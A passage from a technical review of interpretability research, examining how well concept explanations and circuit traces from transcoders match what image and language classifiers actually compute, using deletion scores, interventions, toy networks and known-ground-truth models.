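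They are more cautious about the concepts. They say that a faithful explanation doesn't guarantee interpretable concepts, and that some of FaCT's concepts received low ratings. They consider it an open question whether a model without such concepts could perform as well.

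## Does the prediction change as the trace says when concepts are removed or edited?

Researchers can test a trace by removing concepts. If "wheel" supplies part of the school bus logit, removing "wheel" from the activations should lower that logit. This tests a node. If "curve" contributes to "wheel", removing "curve" should weaken "wheel", which tests an edge. Most published tests of concept explanations test nodes, including FaCT's deletion curves and the Visual Concept Connectome's suppression test.

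Researchers can delete concepts until the prediction fails, insert them into a blank representation until it recovers, copy concept values from one input to another, or cut a single link and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

### Deletion and insertion scores

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, define a score for deletion and one for insertion. Suppose a method has found *r* concepts in a layer and ranked them by importance. For deletion, the researchers set the *k* most important concepts to zero, rebuild the activations from the others, and run the rest of the classifier. They repeat this for every *k*:

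deletion score = (1/(*r* + 1)) Σ (accuracy₀ − accuracyₖ), summed over *k* = 1 to *r*

Insertion starts with every concept at zero and adds them back in the same order. The score is the area under the accuracy curve, divided by the number of concepts:

insertion score = (1/*r*) ∫₀ʳ accuracyₖ d*k*

Higher is better for both. With four concepts, if accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, 10%, 0% and 0%, the drops from 100% add up to 3.4 and the deletion score is 3.4/5, or 0.68. The highest possible score is 0.8, because the formula divides four drops by five. With the 25 concepts that Bhusal and colleagues use, the maximum is about 0.96.

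Their method, FACE, factorises activations as CRAFT does, *A* ≈ *UW*ᵀ, but it also penalises changes to the classifier's output. It minimizes

½‖*A* − *UW*ᵀ‖² + λ KL(*h*(*A*) ‖ *h*(*UW*ᵀ))

where *h* is the rest of the classifier and the KL divergence measures how far apart the two sets of predicted probabilities are. The penalty addresses a real weakness. For images of trains that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly, CRAFT's rebuilt activations led to the right answer only 40% of the time.

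The comparison below covers 10,000 ImageNet images from ten classes and 5,000 images from five classes of COCO, another photograph collection. ICE is an earlier factorisation method.

| Method | ImageNet deletion | ImageNet insertion | COCO deletion | COCO insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.510 | 0.691 | 0.577 | 0.502 |
| ICE | 0.484 | 0.908 | 0.632 | 0.883 |
| CRAFT | 0.752 | 0.932 | 0.691 | 0.861 |
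| FACE | 0.891 | 0.969 | 0.894 | 0.971 |

FACE's deletion score on ImageNet means that accuracy averaged only about 7% over the 25 deletion steps, so the classifier depends on the concepts that FACE ranks highest.

The gap between the methods is harder to interpret, because both scores also depend on how well a method rebuilds the activations. In the formula, accuracy₀ is the accuracy on the rebuilt activations with every concept in place. If it is 40%, the deletion score can't exceed 0.38, however good the ranking is. FACE's objective preserves predictions, so FACE starts with an advantage unrelated to how it ranks concepts.

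It is also unclear how much the penalty contributes. Bhusal and colleagues report that a small penalty improves the scores. But when they varied λ on ImageNet, the KL divergence was 0.302 at every setting from 10⁻²⁵, where the penalty is practically absent, to 10⁻⁵, the value they recommend for that dataset. Larger values made the divergence worse. The starting values for the factorisation mattered far more. FACE's deletion score for the class "golf" was 0.39 when it started from random values and 0.92 when it started from a standard decomposition of the activations.

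The choice of layer also makes the test easier. Bhusal and colleagues take their concepts from just before the final linear layer, where contributions to a logit add up without interacting. The scores are therefore no evidence of whether a ranking would hold under the interactions in earlier layers.

The scores also don't measure whether the concepts are named correctly. For photographs of people with grey hair, CRAFT's top concept highlighted the hair and FACE's highlighted the face, and Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on facial features. Deletion supports the claim that the direction FACE found is important, but testing whether that direction represents the face would require covering the face in some photographs and the hair in others.

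### Why the two scores can disagree

The three school bus classifiers from the section on interactions show how much these scores depend on the network. The scores in the table use the same formulas, with the share of the original logit in place of accuracy.

| | 2*w* + 2*y* | 4*wy* | 4 max(*w*, *y*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion score | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Insertion score | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

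"Wheel" and "yellow" are equally important in all three classifiers, so either can be ranked first, and the scores differ only because the classifiers do. If both concepts are necessary, deleting one eliminates the logit. If either is sufficient, deleting one has no effect, and inserting one restores the logit. A low deletion score of 0.33 might therefore reflect redundant evidence instead of a bad explanation, and scores are comparable only between explanations of the same classifier.

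FACE's results on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, resemble the third column. The classifier sorts faces into four classes by hair colour or whether the person is wearing a hat. FACE's insertion score was 0.971, but its deletion score was only 0.635. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that in such a simple task, a few concepts are enough to restore the prediction, but removing them may not fully disrupt it.

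Redundancy is a particular problem when researchers delete one concept at a time. A ranking based on single deletions would put both of the third classifier's concepts last. Sobol indices, which FACE also uses, reduce the problem because they can include a concept's interactions in its total. But they still give one number per concept, so they don't show which concepts substitute for each other.

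### Copying concepts from one image to another

Setting a concept to zero may produce activations that no photograph would. The replacement values can instead be taken from a real image. Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) did this in *Why Fake?* with a deepfake detector, an Xception network that classifies faces as real or manipulated. They studied 16 concepts in its twelfth block. Each concept has a direction and threshold for detecting it, and a second direction for what it adds to the activations.

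They write an image's activations as a neutral part, for which every concept is exactly at its threshold, plus the concepts' contributions:

*X* = *X*_base + *S*ᵀ*u*

The matrix *S* holds the concept directions, and *u* holds the coefficients for one image. The researchers then combine the neutral part of a source image with the coefficients of a target image:

*X*_new = *X*_base,source + *S*ᵀ*u*_target

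If the concepts determine the prediction, the detector should classify the new activations as it does the target. It did so in 87.34% of cases.

That figure needs a baseline, which Vanian and colleagues don't give. About 21.6% of the test images are real and 78.4% are fake. If the researchers paired images at random and the detector's predictions followed those proportions, source and target would have the same prediction about 66% of the time, so a transfer that did nothing would score 66%. A transfer that damaged the activations so badly that the detector always predicted "fake" would score 78%. On the same assumptions, the reported agreement implies that the transfer succeeded for at least 63% of the pairs whose predictions differed. This would be evidence that the coefficients matter, but much of the prediction would still depend on the neutral part.

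In a second experiment, the researchers strengthened or suppressed chosen concepts in images that the detector had misclassified, which corrected 99.8% of the errors. This shows that the directions can control the detector, but not that those concepts caused the errors. With only two classes, a strong enough push towards one of them may flip almost any prediction. Equally large pushes along other directions would show whether the choice of concepts matters. The researchers also chose the number of concepts partly using these same two scores, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic.

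Concept Traces followed 20 images through a series of edits, such as suppressing "fake mouth" and then adding "real eyes". On average, the logits moved towards the intended class. But the experiments don't show that the concepts match their names. The concept named "fake forehead" was active in 99.9% of the real test images, and "fake neck" in 96.8%. Another concept was active in no image, yet the detector's "real" output had a sensitivity of 0.98 to it, close to the highest score of any concept.

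### Predicting the effect of a rewritten review

Editing the input itself avoids strange activations, provided that the edited input is natural. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) created such edits for text classifiers in *CEBaB*. They started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid people to rewrite them, changing only the food, service, ambiance or noise each time. For example, a writer might turn praise for the lobster into a complaint without changing the comments on the waiter. The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each text, and for 99% of the edits a majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

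The researchers then ran each pair of reviews through a classifier that predicts a rating from one to five stars. The true effect of an edit is the difference between the classifier's two outputs:

effect = *N*(edited review) − *N*(original review)

An explanation method must predict this effect without access to the edited review, and its error is the average distance between the predicted and true effects. If complaining about the food lowers the probability of five stars from 0.7 to 0.1, the effect on that class is −0.6, and a method that predicts −0.4 is off by 0.2. Abraham and colleagues measured errors in the direction of the effects, in their size, and in both together.

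The effect of an edit has to be measured on the classifier's predictions, not on human ratings. When an edit changed the service from bad to good, people's ratings rose by 0.98 stars on average, but those from BERT, a language model trained for this task, rose by 1.42. An explanation that put the effect at 0.98 would therefore be wrong about BERT, even though it matched the human ratings.

Abraham and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including TCAV, with a simple baseline. To estimate the effect of an edit, the baseline finds another real review that has the aspects the edited review should have, then subtracts the classifier's output for the original review from its output for this one. The baseline uses nothing from inside the classifier, yet for BERT it was the best method overall, and only two of the six methods matched it on any measure. One repeatedly finds the directions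 in the activations that reveal a concept and removes them. The other is a surrogate model that predicts the classifier's output from the review's aspects.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to TCAV. The baseline and the surrogate are given the edit to predict and estimated labels for every aspect. TCAV receives neither, so its output is the same whether the writer turns praise into criticism or deletes it. But the removal method also lacked this information and still matched the baseline on direction, so the missing information can't fully explain TCAV's result.

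A baseline that ignores the classifier's internals can do this well, so a good score on CEBaB supports the intervention claim for these aspects but not the mechanism claim.

### Removing concepts that should not matter

Deletion usually makes a classifier worse, but damaging an important layer would do that even if the explanation were wrong. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) avoids this ambiguity by testing a deletion that should improve the classifier if the explanation is right. The researchers trained a text classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so it could rely on gender instead of profession. They traced its output to sparse features, had people judge which of these were irrelevant to the profession, and switched those features off. The classifier then became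 much more accurate on biographies that included men and women in both professions.

General damage would not normally have this effect. The experiment also tests the features' labels, at least for the group as a whole, because removing features wrongly labelled as gender would probably not have removed the bias. The earlier experiment that removed "graffiti" and similar false cues from a vision transformer followed the same logic. In both cases the researchers removed nodes, so the results support the choice of features more than the links between them.

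### From nodes to edges

Even a perfect deletion curve can't confirm a path. Suppose "curve" contributes to both "wheel" and "headlight", each of which has the same activation as "curve", and the logit is

wheel + 3 × headlight

When "curve" is 1, the logit is 4. Deleting "curve" lowers the logit by 4, but this drop would also fit a trace that mistakenly sent three quarters of the influence of "curve" through "wheel".

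To separate the two routes, a researcher first runs the network without "curve" and records the value of "wheel", which is 0. The researcher then runs it on the original image with only "wheel" changed to 0. "Headlight" still receives the original "curve", so the logit falls by 1, to 3. This drop is the influence of "curve" through "wheel". The mistaken trace would have predicted a drop of 3.

Few researchers have tested edges this closely. The table compares experiments from earlier sections.

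| Trace | What the researchers changed | What they measured | Does it test links between concepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Concept Connectome | One concept per layer | Class accuracy | No |
| FaCT | Concepts in ranked order | Logit and accuracy | No |
| ConceptFlow | Weights between linked filters | Accuracy | Links between filters, but not the named concepts |
| Residual replacement model | All the graph's nodes in an earlier layer | Nodes in later layers | Only all links together |
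| Granular Concept Circuits | Links in ranked order | Classifier performance | Yes, in one block |
| Interlayer Concept Graph | Earlier concepts in ranked order | A later concept | Yes, using rebuilt activations |
| Ameisen and colleagues' language-model graphs | Individual features | Later features | Yes, with attention fixed |

The experiments on Granular Concept Circuits and the Interlayer Concept Graph are the best tests of edges here for image classifiers, but their removals were cumulative, so they mainly test how the edges are ranked. Neither set of experiments removed a single named edge and compared the effect with the number on that edge. Ameisen and colleagues came closest to doing this, but in a language model.

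### Edits that a network has never met

Cutting a single edge also makes the network's response even harder to interpret. After the cut in the example above, "headlight" reflects a curve that "wheel" does not. There may be no photograph that produces that combination, so the network could be reacting to unfamiliar activations rather than to the missing link.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build this concern into their definition of faithfulness. An explanation must meet two conditions for a chosen set of interventions. The first, agreement, requires it to predict the effect of each intervention to within a tolerance ξ:

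|actual change in logit − predicted change in logit| ≤ ξ

The second, validity, requires that training has prepared the model for the interventions. The language model, Steerling-8B, learns to fill in hidden words, so hiding a word to measure its importance gives it a kind of input it was trained on. Edits to a concept must use values within the range seen in real activations or sampled during training.

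Agreement is a stricter test than ranking the concepts correctly. In the B-cos example, "wheel" contributed 1.8 to the output, but removing it lowered the output by 2.44. If the contribution is read as the predicted fall, the error is 0.64, which passes with a tolerance of 1 and fails with a tolerance of 0.5. Because the result depends on the tolerance, the example fits Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

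Requiring validity makes sense for a model designed around it, but it would exclude most of the experiments on ordinary image classifiers, which weren't trained with concepts removed from their activations. Those experiments couldn't establish whether a trace is faithful, even if every predicted change occurred. Keeping each concept within its normal range doesn't fully solve the problem either, because an edit can combine normal values in an abnormal way, such as a high value for "wheel" with low values for every other part of a vehicle.

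For existing classifiers, researchers can make edits less unusual by setting a concept to its typical value, or to its value in another image, instead of zero. Comparing the edit's effect with the effect of removing an equally active concept helps rule out general disruption as the cause. Human-written edits, such as those in CEBaB, avoid artificial activations, but they can change several internal concepts at once and can't isolate an edge.

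### Searching for combinations

Deleting concepts one at a time misses redundancy, and cumulative deletion follows only one order. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for sets of concepts that determine a prediction. An abductive explanation is a minimal set that preserves the prediction when every other concept in the vocabulary is erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. A set is minimal if no smaller subset of it would do.

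Suppose a classifier answers "school bus" only when it detects both "wheel" and "yellow". The pair is then the only abductive explanation, and each concept alone is a contrastive explanation. If either concept is enough, each concept alone is an abductive explanation, and the pair is the only contrastive one. The lists of abductive and contrastive explanations therefore show whether the classifier needs both concepts or only one, which separate scores for the two concepts may not.

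Canizales and colleagues' sets describe which class wins, not how its logit was computed. If the school bus logit is 2*w* + 2*y* and the strongest rival has a logit of 3, both concepts are necessary even though they don't interact. The sets can show that a prediction needs a combination of concepts, but measuring an interaction requires the logits.

Confirming that a set of concepts is sufficient could take an enormous number of runs, because researchers would have to keep those concepts and try every combination of the others. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming monotonicity, which means that if the classifier gives its original prediction with some concepts erased, restoring any of them will not change that prediction. One run with all the other concepts erased is then enough to check a set. They report empirical evidence for this assumption.

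The assumption fails when a concept counts against the prediction. Let the school bus logit be 2*y* + 2*w* − 2*l*, where *l* stands for "ladder", and let "fire engine" have a constant logit of 1. With all three concepts present, "school bus" wins by 2 to 1. It also wins with "yellow" alone, so "yellow" passes the single check for sufficiency. But restoring "ladder" then lowers the school bus logit to 0, and "fire engine" wins. The Interlayer Concept Graph's insertion test showed negative contributions in ResNet-50, although a negative contribution to one concept or logit may be too small to change the prediction.

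Canizales and colleagues tested CLIP, ResNet-18 and VGG-19 on photographs of animals and objects and on satellite images, with vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts. They obtained each concept's direction from CLIP's text encoder and used linear maps to translate between CLIP and the other classifiers. They then grouped images on which a classifier behaved the same way, such as cars it recognized correctly or lakes it mistook for pasture.

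Each image could have hundreds of explanations or more, but a few were common to many images. In all four groups analysed in most detail, at least one erasure method produced five or fewer sets of concepts that together covered every image. Sets of one or two concepts typically applied to more images than larger sets. For ships, erasing "harbour" alone changed the prediction in some images. In others, erasing "bay" together with a negative value for "countryside" changed it, which suggests that the apparent absence of countryside was part of the evidence.

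The results depend heavily on how concepts are erased. For correctly recognized cars, the same search algorithm found an average of about 1,602 contrastive explanations per image with one erasure method, 167 with another and 56 with a third. Canizales and colleagues propose the first method, which changes only the part of the activations that the concept directions can describe. When it erases every concept except "harbour", it also leaves in place everything that the vocabulary fails to describe, so calling "harbour" sufficient means that it is sufficient together with that remainder.

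Some common explanations also contained strange concepts. One for ships in CLIP combined "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage", and "fairy" explained some images of annual crops. Canizales and colleagues treat irrelevant concepts as possible signs that a classifier relies on false cues. But the direction obtained from the word "sausage" may overlap with an unrelated visual pattern, and erasing the direction would then remove that pattern. They consider a similar problem in VGG-19, whose explanations were the least plausible, and suggest that the cause may be poor translation to and from CLIP rather than the classifier's own logic.

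## Do traces recover the computation when it is known in advance?

Canizales and colleagues could not determine what caused VGG-19's odd explanations because nobody knows the steps it uses to recognize a ship. The same is true of any ordinary trained classifier. An intervention can show that the output depends on a concept, but researchers cannot compare the trace with the true steps. Some researchers therefore apply a tracing method to a network whose steps they already know and check whether the trace matches. So far, they have done this with toy networks and small language models, and the closest work on images tests something narrower.

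It is hard to build a network whose computation is known in advance. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes two tools for doing so. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so each component has a known role, but the weights don't resemble those produced by training. InterpBench trains a second, more natural transformer to follow the same steps, and penalizes contributions from components that should have no role. This training often fails. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) started with 30 additional programs and produced eight usable networks. In 21 cases the trained network didn't reproduce the program's behaviour, and one program took too long to compile.

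Knowing the true circuit (the components and connections that carry out the computation) doesn't guarantee a strict test either. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that most studies keep all the outgoing connections of the components a method selects, including ones the method didn't identify. A method can therefore score well by finding the right components even if it gets the connections between them wrong.

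### A false feature in a single layer

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, tested transcoders, the sparse networks that imitate a layer, on a network that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs. The network uses two neurons per input:

*y*ᵢ = ReLU(*x*ᵢ) + ReLU(−*x*ᵢ)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so one neuron passes on positive values and the other flips the sign of negative ones. Each output depends only on its own input. A transcoder that Olah trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these features.

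He then added one fixed input, *p*, to the training data many times. It is 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. When *p* made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a new feature that adds the following to the output:

*p* · ReLU(λ *p* · *x* − *b*)

Olah calls this a datapoint feature. It responds to *p* as a whole and outputs the complete answer. Suppose λ is 1 and *b* is 2. For *p*, the feature's activation is 3 − 2 = 1, so it correctly outputs 1 in each of the first three positions. If one of the three inputs is 0, the activation is 0 and the other features have to produce the answer. In Olah's experiment, the ordinary features for those three inputs had shifted so that they no longer activated on *p*.

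The transcoder learned this feature because training penalizes active features. The network's own method needs three active features for *p*, while the datapoint feature needs only itself. With a fixed penalty for each active feature, this avoids two penalties on 5% of the inputs. The reduction grows with both the size of the penalty and the share of repeated data, which fits Olah's finding that the product of the two determines whether datapoint features form.

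A trace of *p* would then contain a single node that receives edges from all three inputs and sends edges to all three outputs. The outputs would be right, but the trace would show an interaction among inputs that the network handles separately. Lowering the second input to 0.5 should change only the second output, but it would lower the datapoint feature's activation to 0.5 and reduce its contribution to all three outputs.

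The same pressure could affect a transcoder for an image classifier. If "yellow" and "wheel" usually appear together in the training photographs, using one feature for the pair is sparser than using two, even if the classifier processes them separately. Olah didn't test this. A combined feature would be correct if the classifier did combine them.

### Matching derivatives

The datapoint feature gives the right output at *p*, but it has the wrong derivatives there. The table shows how fast the first output changes with each of the first three inputs.

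| | First input | Second input | Third input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Datapoint feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The full table of derivatives, with a row for every output, is called the Jacobian, *J*. Olah proposes adding a penalty to the transcoder's training for the difference between the two Jacobians:

‖*J*_network − *J*_transcoder‖²

Computing every entry would take a lot of compute for a real model. He instead multiplies both matrices by a random vector *v* and penalizes ‖*J*_network *v* − *J*_transcoder *v*‖², which is proportional to the full penalty on average. In the toy model, this removed the datapoint feature, but the features for the three affected inputs were still slightly wrong.

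Olah points out that a transcoder could learn features with large weights that are barely active, which would change its derivatives with little loss of sparsity. Olah also notes that matching the model's Jacobian perfectly may be undesirable, because a neuron in a real model often helps represent several features. The Jacobian then includes small effects from features irrelevant to the current input, which a good transcoder should ignore.

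Olah describes the work as very preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in its claims. It shows that a transcoder can learn a false mechanism, but not how often this happens in practice. He also gives a reason to expect the problem to be limited. A transcoder that replaces one layer at a time has to predict the correct values after each layer. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to agree on the contents of memory after every operation would probably be the same algorithm.

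### A computation with a missing step

That reassurance is weaker for the cross-layer transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues used, because a feature in an early layer can write directly to the outputs of later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem using a network with four inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each of which is 1 for true or −1 for false. The network checks whether exactly one of *a* and *b* is true, and exactly one of *c* and *d*.

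The researchers set the weights by hand. The first layer has four neurons:

*e* = ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1)

*f* = ReLU(*b* − *a* − 1)

*g* = ReLU(*c* − *d* − 1)

*h* = ReLU(*d* − *c* − 1)

If *a* is true and *b* is false, *e* is 1. If it is the other way round, *f* is 1, and if the two are equal, both neurons are 0. The neurons *g* and *h* do the same for *c* and *d*. The second layer combines the results:

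*i* = ReLU(*e* + *f* + *g* + *h* − 1)

So *i* is 1 only if each pair contains one true and one false value. Computing the answer takes two steps, and the second depends on the first.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available in each layer, reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Eight first-layer features formed a lookup table. Four each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detected pairs with equal values and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values.

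A trace built from this transcoder would connect the inputs directly to *i*. It would show the network computing *e*, *f*, *g* and *h* but never using them, although the real network's answer depends on them completely. Ordinary transcoders, trained separately for each layer's output, also matched perfectly, but their second-layer features take *e* to *h* as inputs, as the real neuron does.

The sparsity penalty is again the cause. Once an early feature is active, letting it write to another layer adds little to the penalty. Some versions of the penalty join all of a feature's output vectors into one long vector and are based on its length. Four output vectors of length 1 then add √4, or 2, to the penalty, while four separate features with one such vector each would add 4. Computing an answer early and writing it to later layers therefore gives a smaller penalty than building it up in steps.

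The researchers suggest penalizing each layer's output vector separately, which would raise the penalty in this example to 4, but they had not tested the idea. A participant in the online discussion of the work had tried something similar on the language model Qwen 3 and saw little change in how the active features were spread across layers. The participant didn't test whether the resulting circuits were more faithful.

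A feature that writes to many layers can be a reasonable summary when those layers all strengthen the same concept. The chain of "Copenhagen" features described earlier may be an example. The researchers test this by interrupting what one layer passes to the next. The behaviour should largely survive if later layers only reinforce an existing concept, but it should fail if they use an intermediate result to compute something new, as happens in the Boolean network.

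### Signs of skipped steps in language models

Nobody knows the correct circuit in a real language model, so the researchers looked for indirect signs of the same bias. They trained cross-layer and ordinary transcoders on GPT-2 small with matched settings. The cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the ordinary version had similar numbers in every layer. This fits the explanation that early features take over computation from later layers.

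They also compared graphs for dozens of prompts in Gemma-2-2B. With ordinary transcoders, all layers contributed to the predicted word to a similar degree. With cross-layer transcoders, nearly all contributions came from features in the first two layers. This comparison is less controlled than the one on GPT-2 because the two sets of transcoders came from different sources and may differ in other ways.

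For one prompt, the two graphs gave different explanations. Gemma-2-2B completes a passage from the MIT software licence with "sell", after a list of verbs such as "publish" and "distribute". The ordinary transcoder graph showed two groups of features working together, one that promoted forms of "sell" and one that responded to lists of present-tense verbs. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to the second group, and suggested that Gemma had simply memorized the licence.

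On new text, the verb-list features responded in 11 of 20 prompts containing such lists and in none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" in the real licence. In an invented licence, the predictions changed from present-tense verbs to participles such as "publishing" and "printing". This is good evidence that the features affect Gemma's choice of word. It doesn't show that the ordinary transcoders' whole account is right, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the intermediate structure could be an artefact of those transcoders. The Boolean network is also tiny, and with many more inputs a lookup table might need too many features to be worthwhile.

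### Can unfamiliar inputs settle the question?

A participant in the discussion asked for an input on which the cross-layer transcoder and the original network disagree. The participant thought an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. Lange, one of the researchers, agreed that a faithful replacement should behave similarly on new data, but said that faithfulness requires more. Two systems could take different steps to multiply numbers, one using repeated addition and the other the method taught in school, and still give the same correct answer for every input.

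The Boolean network can illustrate both positions. A simple lookup table for it uses four features, one for each combination that should give a true answer. The feature for *a* and *c* true, with *b* and *d* false, is

ReLU(*a* − *b* + *c* − *d* − 3)

The other three features have their signs changed to match their combinations, and the answer is the sum of all four. (The trained transcoder's weights differ from these.) This table agrees with the network on all 16 inputs and on every input between −1 and 1, including fractions the network was never designed for. The two can give different answers for inputs outside that range or when an intermediate value is changed.

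| Inputs *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | Change inside the network | Network's answer | Lookup table's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | None | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9, −0.9, 0.9, −0.9 | None | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2, −1, 1, 1 | None | 1 | 0 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | Set *e* to 0 | 0 | 1 |

Testing on unfamiliar inputs can therefore show that a trace is unfaithful, as in the third row, but agreement on those inputs doesn't prove that a trace is faithful. Either account is good enough for predicting outputs between −1 and 1, but changing the network's behaviour by editing *e* requires the correct one.

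Another participant asked whether a single-layer account was a problem if it could compute the answer faithfully. Lange replied that no single-layer account could be faithful here, because the real circuit has two separate steps. He argued that a transcoder is meant to explain how the original model solved the task, and that perfect reconstruction alone does not achieve that.

The cross-layer transcoders that Chatzoudis and colleagues trained for CLIP may skip steps in the same way. Preserving classification accuracy doesn't rule this out, because the lookup table would preserve it perfectly.

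### Recovering known vectors from a small language model

The toy networks show that a transcoder can go wrong, but they are far simpler than a model trained on natural data. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a test case between the two. Their Sparse Transformer is a five-layer language model trained on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute at a time. The MLP's output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors, which is the kind of decomposition that transcoders and sparse autoencoders are supposed to recover.

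The neurons also mostly make sense to people. One responds to loud sounds, and another to the moral at the end of a story. GPT-4o-mini described 100 randomly chosen neurons based on examples, then used each description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new text. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a conventional model with the same prediction error.

Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on the third layer's MLP. Both had 8,192 features with eight active at a time, so either could in principle have found the true output vectors. For each true vector *u*, the researchers found the closest learned vector *r* and averaged the cosine similarities:

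similarity = (1/*N*) Σ max cos(*u*, *r*), summed over all *N* true vectors

| | Transcoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the true output vectors | 0.709 | 0.465 |
| Normalized reconstruction error | 0.010 | 0.038 |

The transcoder's similarity is 52.6% higher than the autoencoder's. This advantage persisted when Korznikov and colleagues changed the number of active features or the rule for choosing them, with three training runs for each setting. They attribute the advantage to the training task. An autoencoder only has to reconstruct the MLP output it receives, and many sets of vectors may do this well. A transcoder has to predict that output from the MLP's input, so it must also learn when each vector should appear.

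However, the transcoder's features were on average not close to the true vectors, even though its reconstruction error was 1%. A similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. This is still much better than chance, since the closest of 8,192 random directions in the model's 256 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.24.

The measure also uses only the closest match to each true vector, so it doesn't penalize a transcoder for extra features that match nothing, or for one feature that matches several neurons. It is therefore good evidence that transcoders find better nodes than autoencoders in this model, but weaker evidence that any given node is real.

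The experiment did not test edges. An edge between two transcoder features depends on the overlap between the output direction of one and the input direction of the other, so errors in the two directions can combine. Suppose the true directions are identical, with an overlap of 1, and the learned versions are each off by 45 degrees. Their overlap is still 1 if they are off in the same way, but if they are off in opposite ways, they are perpendicular and the edge disappears.

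The Sparse Transformer would allow a fuller test. Korznikov and colleagues found small circuits in it by removing neurons. For 14 of 15 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to preserve at least 95% of the predicted word's probability, and the median was 12. The published comparison covers one layer, but researchers could train transcoders for all five and compare their graphs with the effects of editing these neurons.

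### Transcoder features that are really neurons

The true features of an ordinary language model are unknown, but its neurons are at least part of the model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. This raises the question of what transcoders add.

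Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared the features of 13 public transcoders with the neurons of the language models they imitate. They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both closely match those of one neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 5.9% to 37.1% of the features but 57.9% to 82.8% of all activations. They also made up at least 40% of the late-layer nodes in the graphs from all but one transcoder, which had about 38%. Neuron features were much less common in early layers.

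Shabalin and Piotrowski also used Olah's idea of comparing derivatives. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian, which describes how changes in the layer's input affect its output, had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the real MLP's. The neuron features alone reached the same value, while the other features alone reached only about 0.05. This suggests that edges may be wrong as well as nodes. Even when a feature responds to a recognizable concept, its edges can be wrong about what would change it.

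Another test was to retrain the transcoder with different random starting values. For each dictionary size, the table shows how many features in one version had a close match in the other.

| Features in the dictionary | Features that recurred | Recurring features that were neuron features | Share of activations from recurring features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 20.4% |
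| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

Only about 2% of the features in the largest dictionary recurred. Retraining the transcoder could therefore change most of the nodes in a trace, even if the language model stayed the same. In one training setup, features that didn't match neurons tended to stay close to their random starting directions. This tendency was weaker in another setup, so it may depend on the training method.

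A study of arithmetic shows that some of the matching features affect the model's answers. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B largely to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that matched these neurons, and removing those features' contributions lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Features that matched less closely also wrote to the same part of the activations but had no strong effect.

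Neurons are a useful reference but not a ground truth. Korznikov and colleagues trained a small conventional MLP to copy a layer of the Sparse Transformer, and each neuron in the copy mixed about 150 of the original neurons. A transcoder that correctly separated such a mixture would have features that don't match any single neuron. Some of the derivative mismatch could also come from the small overlapping effects that Olah says a transcoder should ignore.

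Transcoders do capture some concepts that single neurons don't. For 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a transcoder feature whose strongest example contained the phrase, but they almost never found such a neuron. They are unsure whether the model represents these concepts separately. Their results support using neuron features as nodes in late layers, but don't settle the status of most other features.

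They also looked briefly at two cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it tended to resemble a neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. This fits the concern about skipped steps, but they call the result preliminary. They did not intervene on the models to test whether the cross-layer edges were wrong.

### Known parts and known rules in images

The best-known test of this kind for images is *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023), which uses 50 artificial species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. A computer renders the images, so researchers can remove a part cleanly. The training images also include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak is familiar to the classifier. This avoids the main problem with masking patches of ordinary photographs, which is that the resulting images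 are unlike those the classifier was trained on.

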